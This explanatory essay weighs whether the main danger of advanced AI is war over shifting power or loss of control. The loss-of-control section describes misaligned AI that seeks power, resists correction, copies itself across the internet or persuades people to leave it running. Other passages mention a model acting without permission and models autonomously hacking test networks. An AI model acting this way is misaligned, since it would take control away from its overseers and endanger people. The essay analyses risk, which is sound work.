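# Is the main danger from advanced AI human conflict over shifting power, or machines out of control?

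## What the two views claim

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence disagree about its main danger. Those who hold the power-shift view expect AI to change which states and leaders are strong, and fear that people will respond with war, sabotage or domination. Those who hold the loss-of-control view fear AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop or correct, whoever built them. Both forecasts could come true, but the two views disagree about which danger is greater.

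The disagreement became public in September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their systems broke into other organisations' networks during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent. Twenty days later, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for the news site The Intercept, Sam Biddle (2026) objected that the industry, politicians and the press had focused on rogue AI and paid little attention to a real scare between nuclear powers. According to CNN, US forces in that incident prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst used a language model to write a misleading intelligence report.

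### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, excludes tasks where humans already perform near the ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, and treats poetry as a grey area because "better" is hard to define there. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Neither view strictly requires superintelligence. A war could start over AGI, or even over the prospect of it.

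Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A chatbot that flatters people when its developer wanted honest answers is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that affect them. Authors often treat the two as one subject, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of this literature does not define control.

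Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though. People can switch off a misaligned system if it is weak enough. And people could lose control of AI that does what each user wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) how competition could push people to rely on AI for more and more, until society's institutions no longer respond to human feedback.

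A power shift is a change in one actor's military, economic or political strength relative to others. A country can grow richer every year and still lose power if a rival grows faster.

### Accident, misuse and structure

For years analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that somebody used AI to do wrong, for instance to fake a video or guide a bomb. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories describe only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers harm that comes from the situation a technology creates, even when the technology works as designed and nobody abuses it.

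Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to choose quickly between full mobilisation and none. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person had behaved better and asking whether the risk would have fallen much. If not, it is more useful to ask what made the situation so dangerous.

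A war over AI can pass that test even if no AI is used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that escalates early in a crisis, for defensive reasons, because it fears AI could help a rival find and destroy its nuclear forces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes war brought on by an AI race as a second-order effect, and concludes that the remedies depend more on how governments manage their relations than on how developers build and release AI.

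The two older categories of AI risk are still in common use, but they leave out the case of a state that attacks because it fears a rival's progress. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which explained the Anthropic researchers' warnings to a general audience, gave two broad paths to catastrophe: people turn powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. The field's most official survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, and its chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, but not war between states.

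The power-shift view covers misuse, such as a ruler using AI to crush all opposition, as well as structural dangers, such as the pressures on the frightened government. The loss-of-control view covers accidents, which can also have structural causes. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to work. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. Developers racing a foreign rival might skip a safety check for much the same reason and lose control of a far more dangerous system.

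People also disagree about what the labels imply about blame. In the discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter wants a category for negligence between accident and misuse, since negligence might account for most of the risk. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" already assigns blame, as it does for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. That is a fair warning for the power-shift view, since somebody would still have to order the attack.

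### What "main" could mean

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger is the main one, because "main" can mean at least four things.

The "main" danger may mean the likelier one, but comparisons of likelihood are easy to get wrong. Axios reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That isn't enough to support the power-shift view, because he is referring to nuclear war from any cause, and the relevant comparison is with wars that AI helps to bring about.

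Calling one danger the main one may mean that it comes sooner. The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, for example, predicts that deliberate misuse will appear much earlier in AGI's development than accidental harm. The earlier danger isn't necessarily the larger one, since small dangers often arrive first.

Or it may mean that one danger is worse. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* guesses that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technology intact, whereas an AI takeover might leave nobody. That difference in severity can outweigh a difference in likelihood. In an invented example, a war has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity, while a takeover has a 2 per cent chance and would kill everyone. The war is five times as likely, but the takeover's expected death toll is twice as high, and the gap is much wider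 if we also count the generations that would never be born.

Finally, people may mean that one danger deserves more effort, which depends on how much work others already do and on what more work would achieve. This meaning can give a different answer from the other three. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* expresses uncertainty about whether misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest risk, but still says that the world should pay much more attention than it does to dangers other than misalignment. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that work on alignment can do net harm, because it makes AI systems more attractive as products, which brings in money and speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. If that is right, even someone who thinks loss of control is the likelier and worse danger might do better to work on something else.

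### The power-shift argument

Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will change the balance of power, between states and between rulers and ruled, by a large amount and quickly.
2. Changes that large and that quick lead states and leaders to fight, to sabotage their rivals or to dominate those they have overtaken.
3. AI systems stay controllable enough that human decisions, and not the systems' own goals, settle what happens.

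So the main danger lies in what people do about the shift.

The extreme case of the premise about power is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of what might follow if the United States got powerful AI well before anyone else, says it is deeply uncertain whether such a lead is technically possible. It adds that security officials may worry about it more and more anyway, and that rivals who worry enough may be tempted to attack first. The argument about war therefore depends only on states believing that such a lead is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that the incentive for preventive war (an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later) arises if states *believe* that AGI confers a decisive advantage. Domination, however, would require a real lead.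 Proof that AI could never neutralise a nuclear arsenal would therefore refute the fear of domination by that means, but would prevent a war only if the frightened government accepted it.

The premise about fighting rests on the idea that states grow at uneven rates and that the resulting power shifts are a cause of war, which Rendall and colleagues trace to the Greek historian Thucydides. Domination can also happen within a state. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that even a superintelligence under full control threatens an extreme concentration of power, which in the United States could mean the end of liberal democracy. Zachary Burdette and co-authors, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubt the premise about fighting because they hold that decisions to start wars are "fundamentally about politics, not technology". That is a good reply to the claim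 that advanced AI would start a war by itself, but a weaker one to the premise, which is about how politics responds to advanced AI.

Writers on war seldom state the controllability premise, yet the case that conflict is the main danger, rather than one danger among others, depends largely on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if developers solved alignment and every leading AI system used the solution, this by itself would remove only the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. The risks of preventive war and of catastrophic misuse of AI that obeys its owner would remain. People would therefore still pose a danger if alignment were solved, but that is no reason to expect that it will be.

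Someone who doubts that AI will stay controllable can still accept part of the conclusion because of timing. The essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* asks how a country would react to news that another was about to build an AGI fully under its own control. If the country would attack, it would do so before the AGI existed, and no one would find out whether the AGI could have been controlled. This version of the argument supports only the claim that war comes sooner.

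### The loss-of-control argument

This argument needs more steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan and act on their own, and that outmatch people in the skills people would need to stop them.
2. Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend, so some systems will end up with other goals.
3. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so those systems will tend to seek them and to resist correction.
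4. People will not notice, or will not manage to act, before the systems are too strong.
5. The result is permanent and falls on everyone, whichever company or country built the systems.

So the main danger lies in the systems.

The opening premise covers only some capable AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, reports that Anthony Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This would exclude a brilliant system that only designs proteins, or one that answers questions and never acts.

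Rendall and colleagues explain the difficulty with goals through reinforcement learning, a central training method in which a system receives rewards for what it does. The trainer sees the system's behaviour but largely not the reasons behind it, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Even without malice, a superintelligence might harm people as a by-product of taking resources they need, much as the builders of a dam flood an anthill. Rendall and colleagues add that people could not count on switching such a system off, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade somebody to leave it running.

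Human effort can most directly falsify the premise about failing to notice or act in time, and some proponents allow for this in their claim. According to the same review, Ajeya Cotra argues that *without specific countermeasures*, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to loss of control. Someone who expects those countermeasures to be taken could accept this claim and still be optimistic.

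The final premise sets this danger above others. Without it, an escaped AI would be a very large accident from which the world might recover. The premise strongly supports the view that loss of control would be worse than a war most people survive, but not that it is more likely or would happen sooner.

Both arguments assume that AI will become enormously capable. Someone who expects it to remain a useful but unreliable tool has little reason to accept either in its extreme form. The arguments disagree about whether people could control such an AI. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains no power from it. Rendall and colleagues make this point in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy led by itself, but a superintelligence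 that escaped control might end up at the top instead.

### Who holds which view

Advocates of the loss-of-control view state their position more plainly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "anyone" means that the builder's nationality doesn't matter. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Nielsen, who disagrees with this view, reports that many people who work on alignment at the leading AI companies regard loss of control as the core threat. Cotra, Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio (a computer scientist who warns that AI systems may develop a goal of self-preservation) argue that loss of control is a serious prospect, which is a weaker claim than saying it is a greater danger than war.

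It is harder to find writers who assert all three premises of the power-shift argument and then conclude that human conflict is the main danger. Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict, comes close in the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*. De Waal sees reasons to fear AI but "bigger reasons" to fear the people who control it, and writes that rogue AI "was always an improbable threat". De Waal compares the US–China race to the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, a self-fulfilling cycle of escalation, but is more alarmed by the prospect of domination by technology companies and their political allies. On AI as a cause of war, de Waal grants that Burdette's doubts may be right, and replies only that any risk above zero is cause for alarm.

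Biddle instead emphasizes war, but nobody in the ship incident had gained or lost power. An analyst relied on a bad report, under what Biddle calls direct human supervision. Biddle therefore shares the power-shift view's conclusion that people with AI are a more urgent worry than AI without people, but for a different reason. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the AI industry, make a similar argument in a Guardian opinion piece. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they argue that talk of superintelligence distracts policymakers from the more immediate danger of unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

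Nielsen criticizes the choice between the two views, though the argument can look like support for the power-shift view. The 2025 essay argues that the underlying issue is the power that machines confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". Nielsen explicitly does not rule out rogue superintelligence, but worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity and that superintelligence might uncover. On this view, loss of control is one case of the broader problem of too much destructive power. The essay hardly treats war between states over a shifting balance of power as a cause.

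Several other writers share the fears of both views without ranking them. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival may win it, it may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting AGI. They call any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count war as one danger among several, as do Katzke and Futerman, but this does not make them adherents of the power-shift view.

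Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that a disaster would have one main cause. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess" of many smaller failures combined. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in an attack, and a panicked US government withdraws the newest models from general use. Rumours spread about what the hidden models can do, partly because of one or two cases in which a misaligned model acted in the outside world without permission. China starts its own secret programme. Then one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

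## How much power AI could shift between states, and how fast

The power-shift argument rests on the premise that advanced AI will change the balance of power greatly and quickly. The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on whether the rival has nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of superiority that weapons developed with AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most contests, but nuclear-armed opponents could still destroy its cities. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that threat too. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, since a state can't impose its will on all its rivals while some of them can still annihilate it.

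The main obstacle to such a monopoly is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States acquire it by making their weapons hard to destroy all at once, for instance by putting missiles on submarines and moving trucks. The political scientist James Fearon explains how much this protects even weak states in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today an invasion would be too dangerous, and having thousands more warheads has not helped the United States stop North Korea's weapons programme.

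Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. If this remains true in a world with AGI, even an enormous lead would give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. But most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have little such protection unless a nuclear ally were willing to run risks for them.

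### Faster research

Fears of a sudden lead rest largely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI helps engineers write better software and design better chips, which produces AI that is better at the same work, and each success attracts more investment. The systems can also copy themselves, so the number of researchers grows along with their ability. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

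A small lead might then matter more. In a hypothetical case, one country is six months behind another, so at the ordinary pace of progress it lacks half a year's worth of inventions. If research in the leading country becomes ten times as fast, being six months behind comes to mean lacking what would have taken five years to invent at the old pace. The gap stops growing once the follower reaches the same speed, but it doesn't close until progress slows down.

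Some analysts reply, as Rendall and colleagues note, that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. A trained model is a set of files, which a spy can copy much faster than a shipyard can copy a fleet. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the volume with Fearon's, thinks Chinese leaders might even prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then steal the results, expecting to put them to better use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

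However, stealing a model does not give a country the chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A country that stole the best model but had a tenth of its rival's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies. Espionage therefore threatens a lead in computing much less than a lead in know-how.

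### Economic growth and the speed of adoption

AI could also shift power through economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents would in effect turn capital into labour. A country could then expand its workforce by buying chips, rather than only through births and immigration. If two economies start out equal, and one grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 20 per cent, the faster one is about 4.6 times as large after ten years. Before nuclear weapons, a gap that size would have largely determined which country could conquer the other.

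Fearon doubts that new ideas would turn into military power so fast. If an AGI found a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions of design and production, and teach the armed forces to use the drones. The people involved want different things and know things they don't share, and greater intelligence wouldn't end those conflicts. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that this would depend more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI. Even with those gains, the country couldn't safely invade North Korea.

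The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through the economy each have their own speed limits. With electricity, for example, productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

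Narayanan and Kapoor see similar limits on AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash over and over to learn. Tests can also mislead. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Much of what workers know is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it industry by industry. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not by itself cause explosive economic growth.

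Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is too old to show much about AI use in late 2026. They cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Their argument also depends on how quickly people and organisations adapt, and AI that could redesign and run a factory would require less adaptation from people. They set that case aside because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly through institutions but argues that their essay understates its impact.

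A government that feared for its survival might also override some of the limits on how fast AI is adopted. It could waive safety rules and order companies to change what they make, as the United States did with its carmakers in 1942. Even slow adoption can produce a large shift in power if one country takes ten years and its rival takes thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to doubt that the shift will be quick, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will be large.

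### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A strategic monopoly would require more than growth. A state could gain one by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might create a "transparent ocean", in which every missile submarine can be located, and might also pinpoint every mobile launcher on land. In principle, AI would combine faint signals from many sensors, since no single signal would be enough to locate a target. The attacker would then have to hit all the weapons at nearly the same moment, because any that survived could be used to retaliate.

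Small chances of failure become serious when an attack has many targets. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, at least one would survive nearly one time in ten. Real failures wouldn't be independent, and a single software fault could spare dozens of launchers at once.

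Fearon adds that nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators run it every day and learn from its faults. The strike would happen once, against an enemy that had tried to make it fail. An AI system could simulate it, but the simulation would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

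The defender can also make the problem harder. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining the sensor data might be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the task as difficult as the defender likes. No intelligence can predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. If submarines could be found anywhere in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal, where the other's submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

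Fearon argues only that AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence of success against a nuclear state that has arranged its forces well. The argument is weaker for a country with a few poorly hidden missiles, or one that needs years to build new submarines when its rival has improved its sensors in months. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more promising against forces that stay as they are. He expects the threatened state to respond, but says the speed of its response would depend on politics and organisation. He also makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He has no answer to that, and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

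### Missile defence

A state could also escape retaliation by shooting down whatever its rival launched. Fearon considers this even harder than a disarming strike. The rival can add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and orbiting weapons that change course unpredictably. A missile defense must not let even a few warheads through, and nobody can test it at full scale.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices the same way. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there. A merchant ship could release an underwater drone near a port. Russia has already taken a step in this direction with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Fearon thinks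 Russian worries about American missile defences contributed to its development.

These countermeasures would preserve deterrence, but AI could still make the world less safe by prompting states to adopt them. Nuclear devices hidden near an enemy's cities are harder to guard than missiles in a silo, and their discovery could start a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore the ability to retaliate might be dangerous as well as expensive.

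### Cyber operations

Software needs no factory, so cyberweapons avoid many of the delays in arms manufacturing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, and class it as a source of subnuclear dominance. Cyberweapons would be less useful for a disarming strike against a nuclear state. Fearon points out that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it further. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An attacker who cut the links anyway would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

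Fearon grants that in a conventional war, by contrast, a state could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if its AI found every weakness in its own systems and disabled the enemy's command networks at the same moment. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

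AI models are quickly getting better at hacking computer networks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

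These results are limited evidence of what AI could do in a war. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' underlying ability, not what members of the public can do with them. This matters less for war than for crime, because a state that built or seized a model could switch the safeguards off too. It matters more for war that, as Thesis9 explains, no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Armed forces at war would be watching their networks. Disabling an air defence system at the minute when bombers arrive is also harder than breaking into a company network, and controlling weapons that have no connection to the internet is harder still.

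Tests by the security company Irregular, in which GPT-6 Astra tried to attack real software and hardware, also suggest a limit for now. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Given how much changed between April and December, models may pass that limit before long.

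Whether these abilities give one state an advantage depends on who else has them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. As of September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC did see a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers relied on cheap models that anyone can download, and exploited no new weaknesses. So far, the practical effect has been to help many small attackers at once, which may make every country less secure without making any of them dominant.

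### The gap between the United States and China

Even a large lead in AI has to pass through several stages before it becomes power over a rival. CNAS examines these stages by assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
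- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

The CNAS study includes loss of control, which is unusual in a study of national power. A country that lost control of its AGI could end up weaker for having built it first. CNAS also finds that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases a country might not be able to turn AGI into power at all. CNAS acknowledges that these findings come from structured speculation about the future, so they are more useful for finding missing steps in an argument than for estimating how large a shift in power will be.

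Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, finds missing steps in this claim. He asks what the lead would be in, and whether it would last beyond the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, so a country might have the best model and still be unable to build enough drones.

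Some measures of the US–China gap in AI show a larger American lead than others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three from Europe. That count measures activity two years ago and gives minor models the same weight as major ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese and trail the strongest American systems by some months. A gap of months would matter a lot during an intelligence explosion, but not much if AI takes decades to transform an economy.

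The American lead in computing looks wider. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although sources disagree about what counts as one, and the number of buildings is a poor guide to the chips inside them. Much of the American lead in chips depends on policy and on Taiwan, which is central to chip production. In September CNAS (2026) listed China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology among the major decisions Washington still had to make. China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and could power a great many chips if it could buy or make them.

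None of this amounts to a decisive strategic advantage for either country. The United States leads in models but has no monopoly on them, and China has strengths in electricity. The gap in models can also shrink. In a report on the competition, JPMorganChase expects China to develop technology comparable to the newest American models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The two countries may also have different goals. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

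### Real and believed shifts

Governments will have to act on estimates of these shifts that may be badly wrong. Officials can count a rival's missiles from satellite photographs, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count and that tests of them are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. CNAS divides the pursuit of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive in a single event and outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival.

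*Infinite Potential* describes an exercise run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold that it said represented AGI, and that it wanted direct help from the government. A company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate, and participants found that they first had to judge whether such technical claims were true, including those implied by the timetable of a Chinese "moonshot" programme.

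Mueller likewise thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war than AGI's real consequences. Many people who advise those leaders start from the opposite assumption to Fearon's. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo addressed to the president, called for similar "moonshot" programmes and for American domination of the field. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that this way of thinking has taken hold in Washington and raises the risk of a war with China, possibly over Taiwan.

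Analysts who doubt that the shift would be large may still advise preparing for confrontation. CNAS denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but it recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

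## Why states attack rivals that are gaining power

A government that expects AI to strengthen its rival still needs a reason to fight. War kills people and destroys wealth on both sides, so both countries would gain by agreeing beforehand on whatever settlement a war would produce. The central puzzle of political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why states sometimes fight anyway.

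Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 to each. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and a war would cost each country 20. Fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker one. If they agree that the stronger country gets 70 and the weaker one 30, both do better than by fighting. The same is true of any division that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80.

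Many familiar explanations of war don't show why governments fight instead of making a deal. A leader may expect a war to bring more gains than losses, but a deal could bring the gains without the losses. The lack of a world government means that nothing stops countries from attacking each other, but it doesn't explain why they would choose the more destructive way to settle a dispute. Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational, and that others start wars whose harm falls on their citizens, but he asks what could stop even sensible governments from making a deal. His two main answers are private information, which can lead governments to misjudge each other, and commitment problems.

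He gives less weight to the idea that some things cannot be divided, because governments can compensate each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even disputes over such things leave room for agreements that both sides prefer to war, but nobody can make the two sides keep to them.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. A rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise to act moderately later. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise. The declining state foresees this. It may never expect an invasion, but according to Fearon, it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger.

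The Gulf War of 1991 illustrates the difference. On Fearon's reading, the United States fought to prevent Iraq from gaining enough control over the world's oil to dictate terms to countries that needed it. Nobody in Washington thought Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States.

Neither side has to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen. Fearon assumes both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is getting stronger. He also points out that the declining state has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of giving in to larger demands, the rising state could not exploit its new strength, and there would be no need for war now.

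Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of conflict that look different. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating suddenly loses power because it gives its opponent the chance to strike. When the disputed object is a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, a state that gives up part of it will be weaker in the next negotiation. Advanced computer chips are also a source of strength, so a country that handed some over to settle a dispute about AI would be less able to resist the next demand.

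### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how fast a decline has to be before it leads to war. Two states dispute a province that yields an income of 1 each year. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year, but only with a lower probability p2 from next year on. The winner keeps the province for good. The declining state values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit this year, where d is less than 1. War costs it the equivalent of c per year forever.

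An income of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so a war this year is worth

(p1 − c) / (1 − d).

If the two states keep the peace, the most that the rising state can give up this year is the whole income, 1. From next year on it will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is p2 − c per year. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p2 − c) / (1 − d).

The declining state fights when war is worth more than peace, and the comparison simplifies to

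p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c).

If p1 = 0.6, d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, war this year is worth (0.6 − 0.2)/0.1 = 4, or four years' income from the province. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 0.12, so the state fights only if p2 is below about 0.53. The table shows how much the rising state would have to give up this year to make peace worth 4 as well.

| Chance of winning from next year (p2) | Value today of peace from next year on | Payment needed this year | Result |
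|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 3.42 | 0.58 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 3.15 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 0.50 | 2.70 | 1.30 | War |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.10 | War |

If p2 is 0.50, the rising state would have to give up 1.3 this year, and it has only 1 to give. It would promise the remaining 0.3 for next year, but when next year came, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

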